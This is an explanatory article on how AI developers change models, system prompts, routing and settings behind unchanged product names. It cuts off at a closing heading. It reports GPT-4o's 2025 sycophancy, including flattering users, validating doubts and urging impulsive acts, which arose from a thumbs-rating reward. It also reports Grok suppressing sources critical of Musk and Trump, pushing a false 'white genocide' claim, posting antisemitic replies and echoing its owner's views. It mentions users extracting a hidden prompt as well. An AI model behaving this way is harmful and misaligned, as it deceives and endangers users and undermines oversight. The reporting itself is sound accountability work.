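# Unannounced model updates and routing behind stable AI product names

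## What a model name stands for, and what can change behind it

Most people use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as a service. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the user sees a text box and a product name such as "GPT-4o" or "Claude Fable 5". Programmers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they also choose a model by name.

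An AI product name stands for a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, along with much other software. The developer can change any of this without changing the name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o under the same name in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days. Such a change is a *silent change* if, when it takes effect, the developer does not announce it to the people who rely on the name.

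Programmers who build on someone else's code library normally get numbered versions, so they can test a new one and decide when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that hosted language models break with this practice, because the provider can update weights, safety policies and serving systems while the address to which programs send their requests stays the same. People outside the company then have to work out whether anything changed, and it is often unclear how much they can learn without relying on what the developer tells them.

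### From message to answer

When a user types a question into a chat application, the application's *harness*, the software that manages prompts, memory, tools and settings, adds other text around the question before sending it to a model. This text includes the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's instructions about tone, length or subjects to avoid and is usually hidden from the user. The developer can edit it without training the model, and OpenAI has released a corrective edit in a single night. Such an edit can still have a large effect because language models react strongly to small differences in wording, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper lists Claude among the few closed products whose developer publishes any part of the system prompt. Users of most other products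 can't compare the current prompt with earlier versions.

The harness also selects what the model receives from earlier in the conversation, and from past conversations if the product has a memory. Long histories cost money to resend, so the software compresses them or drops parts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such rule for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which clears the model's older reasoning from a session idle for more than an hour to make the session cheaper to resume. A developer can ship or withdraw such a rule with an ordinary software release. People using a chat window may notice only that the model seems forgetful. Programmers sometimes get more information. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Agents API began compacting context in the background by default on 30 October 2026. OpenAI warned that this might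 use more tokens (the units of text for which customers pay) and left developers a setting to turn it off.

With each request, the product sends the text and a *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels for that model, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. More effort generally means better output and a longer wait. The default is a single value, so a developer can change or restore it almost at will. If a developer lowers it, users may notice only that answers arrive sooner, unless the application displays the setting.

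*Safety classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden content, can block a message or trigger a *fallback*, which passes the message to a different and usually less capable model. A classifier sits outside the model, so the developer can retune it or restore the old settings without new training. Filters that alter an answer are much harder to spot than a refusal, and Michaelov and colleagues observe that developers generally don't document them.

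Some products also have a *router*, which selects one of several models to answer each message. Two consecutive messages in one conversation can therefore go to different models, and the user knows only if the product shows which model was selected. The developer can also change the routing rule to send a larger share of traffic to a cheaper model, without altering the models themselves.

Changing a model's weights takes the most preparation. OpenAI says that for its GPT-4o updates, it trained a base model further on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the training system rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. It then tested the updated model before releasing it. Swapping finished weights in or out is much faster, and OpenAI has done each in a day or two. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May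 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it in ChatGPT. Such an update can change anything from the model's tone to its arithmetic without any change to the name.

The serving layer underneath consists of the chips, the numerical routines, the format in which the software hands text to the model, and the precision with which the machine stores the weights. Providers can move requests between machines or software versions at any time. Users cannot see these changes, but the serving layer does affect the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have performed differently at different hosts. This is consistent with differences in text templates, serving software and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits).

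So when a chatbot's behaviour changes, an outsider has at least seven possible causes to consider. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, in which the user observes a compound system and cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of everything around it.

### Aliases and pinned versions

Programmers can choose between two kinds of model name, a choice that users of chat applications mostly lack. The provider may point an *alias* at a newer version, while a *pinned version* is meant always to serve the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a program that requests `claude-sonnet-4-5` gets the most recent dated release of that version. One that requests `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` gets the release of 29 September 2025 for as long as Anthropic serves it.

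A name's form does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since the 4.6 generation, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version even though it has the same form as the alias above. (Developers can look up the identifier behind an alias with an API request documented in Anthropic's *Get a Model*.) At OpenAI, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, and `chat-latest` points to the newest model in ChatGPT. According to its changelog, OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to new versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* explains that snapshots let developers lock in one version, but the only name it lists under that heading is `chat-latest` itself, so there is no fixed version to lock in. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language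 models, had called an earlier alias of the same kind, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

Google promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias such as `gemini-flash-latest`. It says only that models with "stable" names "usually don't change".

Pinning covers less than it seems to. Anthropic states that the weights stay fixed for a given identifier, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. (This router is part of the machinery behind one identifier; Anthropic does not describe it as choosing between models.) On the same page, Anthropic also says that it does not update the weights "or configuration" of an existing identifier. It is unclear how a fixed configuration fits with changeable sampling logic, and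 a developer who needs to know exactly what is frozen would have to ask. Pinning a model in the API also does not fix the system prompt or memory rules of a chat application that the developer builds on it.

A user who pins a model version relies on the provider's promise not to change it. The provider's software supplies the identifier that comes back with an answer, and that identifier would read the same if the weights were different. Michaelov and colleagues write that a researcher using a closed provider would need a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions, and some assurance that both are trustworthy. They knew of no provider that offered all three.

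### Kinds of change and kinds of notice

A *deliberate update* replaces something for everyone, and the developer intends it to last. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe answers that are easier to read and less often overlong. In an *experiment*, the developer gives some users a variant and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI runs such A/B tests on a small number of users before it releases an update, so two people with the same subscription can be using different models at the same time. A *fault* is a change that nobody intended, and repairing it is also a change. When OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, results on visual tasks improved under unchanged names, and the company advised developers who work with images to rerun their tests.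 In a *per-message switch*, a router or a fallback sends one message to a different model, and the next message may go back to the original.

These differ greatly in what explanation a developer owes the user, but they can look identical to the user, who sees only an answer that seems off.

A *general notice* is a public statement that some kind of change or routing happens, such as a line in release notes, a help page, or OpenAI's remark that it will "regularly" update the model behind `chat-latest`. A *per-response notice* is attached to one answer and identifies the model or safeguard that produced it. The difference matters most for experiments and per-message switches, because a user who has read that some messages go to another model still does not know whether a particular message did.

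OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes `system_fingerprint`, a code that comes with each API response and changes when the company alters its configuration in ways that may affect the output. The code identifies neither a model nor a safeguard, so a developer has to guess what a new one means. Its value for spotting updates is also doubtful. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that four calls to one GPT-3.5 model name returned two different codes. The model was old and the trial tiny, but the result shows that a new code does not necessarily mean a new model.

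### Specifications, system cards and the reach of a test

Developers publish *model specifications*, which set out how they want their models to act, and *system cards*, which report a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec and uses it to train and evaluate new versions. A specification can stay valid through any number of updates, but a system card's measurements apply to the model as it was when tested. OpenAI ties its system cards to "big new launches", so a smaller update can reach users under the old name while the old card remains the latest available. Test results also depend on the weights, system prompt, effort level and classifiers that the testers used, so a score from the API at maximum effort is weak evidence of how the model will perform for a chat user on the default setting.

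Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how far an audit result can go out of date. He built a mock venture fund in which language models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He repeated the audit over 13 months, using 248,400 API calls. Of the four models he tested in September 2025, the providers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the access path he used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium it gave them had shrunk by about a fifth.

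Facchini separates "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. The distinction is useful but hard for outsiders to apply, because they cannot tell from the answers alone whether the weights or something around them changed. He says an audit measures "the model that one identifier returns on one date".

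### Why the same model gives different answers

A model does not always give the same answer to the same question, even when nobody has changed anything, which makes unannounced changes harder to police.

The main reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, typically with the formula

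$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random according to them. $T$ is the *temperature*: a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, a high one spreads it out. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw near the start can lead to a different answer altogether. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how this grows in systems that act as well as write, where a different word can become a different search query or a different edit to a program.

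Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the numerical routines add things up in a different order for different batch sizes, which depend on how busy the server is. Other users' traffic can therefore change the scores in a conversation slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied.

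According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of a single prompt on standard software produced 80 different answers in one trial, while routines that kept the order of addition fixed produced only one. These routines reportedly slow matrix multiplication, the central calculation, by about 20%, which gives providers some reason not to use them.

Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of the same models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the top-scoring token. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), at a commonly used level of numerical precision, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up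 to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Users could easily mistake differences of that size for a change of model.

API users can reduce the noise but not remove it. Some OpenAI interfaces accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, but OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns of a small chance that answers differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint match. According to OpenAI, developers cannot set the temperature or see token probabilities on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

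Suppose a model gets a certain question right 80% of the time, and a silent change lowers that to 70%. A user who asks once before the change and once after has a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) of seeing a right answer followed by a wrong one. With no change, the chance would still be 16% (0.8 × 0.2). A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model changed. Telling the two situations apart takes many answers from before and after the suspected change, and a statistical test to compare them.

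## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, many ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had changed. It had become lavish with praise and reluctant to disagree, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear that is known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually detailed account of how it had trained, reviewed and released it. Outsiders can learn a lot from this account about how a model changes while its name stays the same, but they have to take most of it on trust because it contains no test scores, reward weights or prompt text to check.

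### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In that Friday's entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said that GPT-4o now handled memories better and solved more problems in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but said nothing about praise or agreement.

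By Saturday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In OpenAI's timeline, staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they had expected.

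Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it could change fastest. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, thought the edit had removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", but he inferred this from the lack of a denial, and OpenAI had not confirmed it. A new prompt was unlikely to fix the problem completely. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and can't simply be switched off. OpenAI says the edit reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o.

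The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would follow later that day. So for some hours, free and paid accounts could have been running different weights under the name "GPT-4o".

The best-known example of the flattery comes from Reddit, where a user had described a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". In the reply that Willison reproduces, GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", and credited the user with thinking through production, safety, marketing and positioning. According to the title of the Reddit post, the model also advised putting $30,000 into the business. A single conversation, shared because it was funny, can't show how common such answers were. Once OpenAI had moved all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT back to the old version,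 nobody could check by rerunning the prompt there.

OpenAI itself described more serious problems. It said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. Its description includes no sample conversations or counts for any of these. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. At that scale, a fault that harmed one user in 100,000 would have harmed 5,000 people.

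### How OpenAI made and reviewed an update

Such updates were routine for OpenAI. The company describes its five major updates to GPT-4o as focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six GPT-4o updates between August 2024 and 25 April 2025, and it is unclear which five the company means. Some of them changed the model substantially. The January 2025 update moved its training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, and OpenAI warned users to expect more emoji.

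To make an update, staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into a single model, and evaluate that model for release. In the reinforcement learning stage, the training system rates each answer by several *reward signals*. According to OpenAI, these cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The signals chosen and their weights determine how the finished model behaves.

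OpenAI then put the candidate model through four kinds of review. In offline evaluations, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to it at length and judged whether it felt right. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The last review was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage.

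### A reward for agreement

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

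A toy calculation shows how that can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. OpenAI has not published its formula, so suppose that the training system simply takes a weighted average,

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the share given to user ratings. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs; a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$ the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With $w = 0.4$ the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more likely, although the primary signal still rates it lower. Two adjustments that each add 0.2 to $w$ would both pass a test by themselves and fail in combination.

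OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hedged most of it, saying that the changes "may have" tipped the balance toward sycophancy and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw that a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

OpenAI's two published explanations don't fully agree. The first described thumbs ratings as one of the ways OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, as if this were ordinary practice, and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. About three days later, OpenAI wrote that the April update had introduced an additional signal based on these ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps earlier updates used them differently.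 Outsiders can't tell whether they did, so they can't tell how much the new signal was to blame.

### Why the review missed it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a condition of release. Sycophancy was also not on the list of things to look for in hands-on testing. The offline evaluations generally looked good because they did not measure sycophancy.

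The A/B test also looked good, but its design seems to have been flawed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs ratings, and a model trained to please raters will tend to get good ratings. The test could confirm that the training had worked, but it was poorly suited to showing that the training had the wrong target. It also measured people's reactions over a limited period, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to how their use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

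Only the spot checks raised concerns. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well and that test users liked. It released the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The testers were the only people in the process whose job was to notice problems that no metric covered, so overruling them on the basis of metrics defeated the purpose of asking them. However, OpenAI does not say how many testers objected or how strongly, and a company that shelved every update somebody found odd would release very few. OpenAI more or less accepted the point about metrics afterwards. It undertook to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch,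 even when the evidence is qualitative and an A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give early feedback.

### What the Model Spec did and did not do

OpenAI's published specification for how GPT-4o was supposed to behave already discouraged sycophancy, so a user who read it that weekend would have been badly misled about the model's actual behavior.

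The Model Spec had little influence on the release. Agreement with it was one of several considerations in the reward signals, and the staff who did the spot checks knew the specification well. OpenAI had extensive tests for some subjects it covers, such as which instructions take priority and what content is forbidden, but had none for sycophancy, so the model could depart from the specification there without failing a test. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals isn't enough unless strong evaluations back them up.

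The specification had practical uses. The testers who felt that something was off were judging the model partly against the values in it. It also let outsiders call the flattery a defect by OpenAI's own standard, when the company might otherwise have defended it as a matter of taste. But a sentence in a specification does not show that the current model complies with it. Establishing that requires knowing whether the developer tests for compliance and whether a bad result would stop a release.

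### OpenAI's reasons for saying so little

OpenAI says it didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It also conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. They included an entry dated that Friday, the day the rollout finished, so the update was not strictly silent, at least from then on. But the entry described improvements in memory and science and omitted the change that people encountered.

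An earlier GPT-4o update fits the definition better. Digital Trends (2024) reported that on 12 August 2024 the official ChatGPT account told users about a new GPT-4o that had been live "since last week". OpenAI declined to specify how it differed from the old one, writing in its notes that it would like to, but that measuring and describing changes in model behaviour was an open research problem. In another statement, OpenAI described making an update as an "artisanal, multi-person effort".

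An update's apparent subtlety is a weak reason not to announce it. OpenAI judged the April update to be subtle using the same evaluations that had missed the problem, and a developer cannot be sure a change in behaviour is small if it cannot measure that change well.

A better reason is that changes are hard to describe. Training can slightly alter thousands of behaviors, and no list would be complete. Still, OpenAI can publish the date of a change without understanding it, and the date would be very useful to anyone trying to work out whether an odd run of answers is due to chance or a new model. OpenAI has also shown that it can be specific when it wants to, as it was about the training dates and the emoji in January 2025.

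In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it does for major launches. Later in the post it made a weaker commitment, to "try to communicate" even subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. This wording lets OpenAI decide which changes are meaningful, a judgement it had just got wrong.

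### The record since May 2025

OpenAI publishes two sets of notes relevant to the promise, the *ChatGPT release notes* and the *Model Release Notes*. The table lists the main changes recorded in either set, up to August 2026, to text models that kept the same name.

| Date of change | What changed | What OpenAI published | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o's system prompt, so that it calls the image generator when it should | One sentence | Model notes |
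| About the start of June 2025 | A new o4-mini version, meant to improve answer length | Nothing until OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June | Model notes |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5's default personality, made warmer | Reason, sample phrases and a result on sycophancy | ChatGPT notes |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant's handling of users in distress | Purpose, expert involvement and a related change in routing | Both |
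| 10 January 2026 | Thinking time in GPT-5.2 Thinking | Nothing until 4 February | Both |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, for a more conversational tone | The aim, without the text of the prompt | Both |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's style, made more measured | A short description | Both |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant's habit of ending on a teaser | One sentence quoting the phrases | Both |
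| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's style and length | A short description | Both |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's advice, planning and shopping help | Several paragraphs | ChatGPT notes |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and focus | One sentence | ChatGPT notes |

Most of these changes got an entry dated to the day OpenAI began making them, and some were so small that the company probably wouldn't have announced them before. It even posted notices when it replaced the fallback models, which take over once a user reaches a limit and don't appear in the model menu. The entries for 2026 can be partly checked against OpenAI's separate changelog for programmers. That changelog lists three days on which OpenAI moved the alias `chat-latest`, and the company posted a matching ChatGPT entry on each of them. Both records come from OpenAI, so their agreement doesn't show that either is complete.

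Two entries in the table are clear lapses. About a month after the promise, OpenAI wrote that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, and no earlier entry had mentioned it, so anyone relying on the notes did not learn they had been using a new version until OpenAI announced the rollback.

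The other lapse lasted longer. Paying ChatGPT users can set the reasoning effort, which the app calls thinking time, to levels such as Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened thinking time at the Light and Standard levels and, by mistake, at Extended as well. On 3 February it shortened Standard again. It disclosed all these changes on 4 February, when it restored Extended. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less thinking time than that setting had previously given them. They had the least reason to expect this, since Extended had been the default on the Plus plan until September 2025 and choosing it meant declining the faster setting.

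OpenAI said it made the deliberate cuts because users prefer faster responses. This may well be true on average, and it is a fair reason to change a default, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't mention the change. Read literally, the promise covered only "updates to the models", and thinking time is a setting. That distinction doesn't help a user who gets a hastier answer under the same label. OpenAI added that it adjusts thinking time periodically and will continue to do so, but it didn't commit to announcing each change.

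The entries vary greatly in usefulness. The best is perhaps a sentence from 16 March 2026, in which OpenAI said it was reducing teaser phrases and quoted some, including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". Anyone with saved conversations from before and after the change can count these phrases. The August 2026 claims of "more reliable facts" and "more focused answers" are almost impossible to test. The August 2025 entry on GPT-5's warmer personality comes closest to what OpenAI had promised. The company called the differences subtle but announced them anyway, gave examples such as "Good question", and reported no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality in its internal tests. By then it had the kind of test it had lacked in April, though outsiders still had to take its word for the result.

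OpenAI has done worst on known limitations. In June 2025 it included sections on them for two updates, warning that ChatGPT's voice mode could produce unintended sounds resembling advertisements or background music and that search could give longer answers. None of the chat-model updates in the table has such a section, and neither does the GPT-6 Pro entry of 16 October 2026, where OpenAI listed faster responses, better tool use and the ability to run several agents in parallel.

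The entries also take some effort to find. Several updates appear in only one of the two sets of notes. The July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, for example, is only in the *Model Release Notes*. In the *ChatGPT release notes*, model changes are listed among entries on sticker packs, payment methods and restaurant bookings. OpenAI promised a notice inside the product for a memory upgrade in June 2026, but its entries on model updates mention no such notice. Its "proactive" communication has therefore mostly meant a web page that users must think to visit.

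It is often impossible to tell whether users or OpenAI noticed a problem first. In April 2025, complaints were circulating before the company acted. OpenAI says its own monitoring caught the o4-mini problem, but it does not say how it discovered the mistake with Extended thinking. It made both late disclosures while reversing a change. If it had been content with an unannounced change, it would have had no reversal to report and might not have published an entry at all. The two known lapses are therefore a minimum, and nobody can establish the true number from OpenAI's notes.

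## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was mostly in the model's weights. That same year, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures that it blamed on hidden instructions to its chatbot, Grok. Grok answers questions in xAI's own apps and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok and get a public reply. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the second failure, which makes Grok a good test of how much outsiders can check when a company publishes its prompts.

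### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

On the weekend of 22–23 February 2025, users asked Grok 3 "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" with its "Think" setting on. The reasoning displayed before the answer included a reference to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this behavior once. VentureBeat reported that an X user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of the instruction, which read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Walls, it was in the part of the prompt that handles search results.

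Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led engineering, confirmed the change. In posts quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. The employee had come from OpenAI and, he wrote, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. TechCrunch found that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning. It is unclear when the instruction went live, and so how long it lasted.

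The wording, effect and removal of the instruction are well established, since users documented them and xAI confirmed them. Babuschkin is the only source for who made the change and why. Even if his account is entirely correct, one employee was able to change what Grok told users about the company's owner without a second person's approval.

Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately did not protect its system prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. The prompt did include an instruction not to display it, which he said was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident, according to The Decoder. In February, users could therefore see the prompt only by getting Grok to reveal it despite that instruction.

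### May: "white genocide"

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white people there are the victims of an extermination campaign. The replies went on for several hours, according to Platformer. On Thursday night xAI posted an explanation, quoted by Gizmodo, saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies.

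xAI neither named the person nor published the instruction. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the narrative as real and to raise it even when the question was unrelated. This fits the replies, but a language model can invent an account of its own instructions. Outsiders had good evidence of the effect, because the replies were public, and none of their own for the time of the change or for its being unauthorized. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible, The Decoder reported.

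If both of xAI's explanations are right, its controls over the prompt failed twice in twelve weeks. The person responsible in May had bypassed the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised more checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that records the date and content of each edit, or *commit*. According to the xAI statement reproduced by IT-Online, the public would be able to review the prompts and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

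Outsiders can inspect the published prompts but not the review process or the monitoring team, so they can judge whether the remedy worked mostly by the prompts.

### July: antisemitic replies

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had changed the system prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The same day, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic comments, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

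The company's explanation changed over the following days. On 8 July the Grok account wrote that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and could quickly "update the model" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users.

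On Saturday 12 July xAI apologised and gave a much more specific account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It said that an update to code "upstream" of the @grok bot had reactivated deprecated instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update was live for 16 hours. It would therefore have ended at about 3 PM Pacific time (6 PM Eastern) on 8 July, which roughly fits Engadget's report that Grok's replies stopped that evening. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, and was publishing the new prompt.

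Musk's comments that day make the last claim harder to accept in full. According to Maginative, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler", and that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped the company's next foundation model would do better. He may have meant Grok's politics in general rather than the events of 8 July. Still, the two accounts are compatible only if the old instructions triggered a tendency already in the model's weights, which would make the prompt only part of the cause.

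According to The Decoder's summary of xAI's explanation, the old instructions made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. So anyone reading the repository on 8 July, less than eight weeks after xAI had promised to make every prompt change public, would have seen a prompt without the line that xAI later blamed.

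xAI's account does suggest how this could happen. If the instructions came in through the software that assembles the prompt, nobody had to edit the prompt itself, and a rule requiring review of prompt edits would not have caught them. The line about biased media, which users had complained about, seems not to have been the cause in xAI's view, because the corrected prompt still told Grok to assume bias in the media and on X. Nobody outside the company could test this by running the bot with one instruction removed at a time.

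The repository was much more useful a week later, when xAI reported two problems with Grok 4, its new model. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that its answer would match theirs. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit, so Willison could identify the most relevant new line, an instruction for Grok to base its responses on its "independent analysis". Anyone could read the change and then ask Grok the same two questions.

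### Whether the published prompts are current

xAI's record of keeping the repository up to date is poor. A listing on xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 gives 2 September as the date of the last update. In January 2026 an Ars Technica report, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, found that xAI had last updated the published safety rules two months earlier. At the end of May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, put the last commit at "6 months ago" and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive".

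xAI released a new consumer model in that interval. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the model was by then available in the company's web and mobile apps. Either Grok 4.20 was running on instructions that xAI had last edited in late 2025, or the repository had fallen behind. The second seems likelier. By April *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, listed separate prompts for "Grok 4.2" with several personalities, although nobody outside xAI can confirm that they are genuine. That month Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely in 2025, so perhaps he no longer thought it counted.

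xAI also seems to have stopped promising publication. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, names system prompts as one of the safeguards that enforce the company's refusal policy, next to safety training and filters, but contains no commitment to publish them. In July 2026 xAI did release the full code of Grok Build, its programming tool, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers. The release includes the tool's system prompts but, as Willison notes, arrived as a single commit, so it shows no earlier versions.

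### Whether they match what runs

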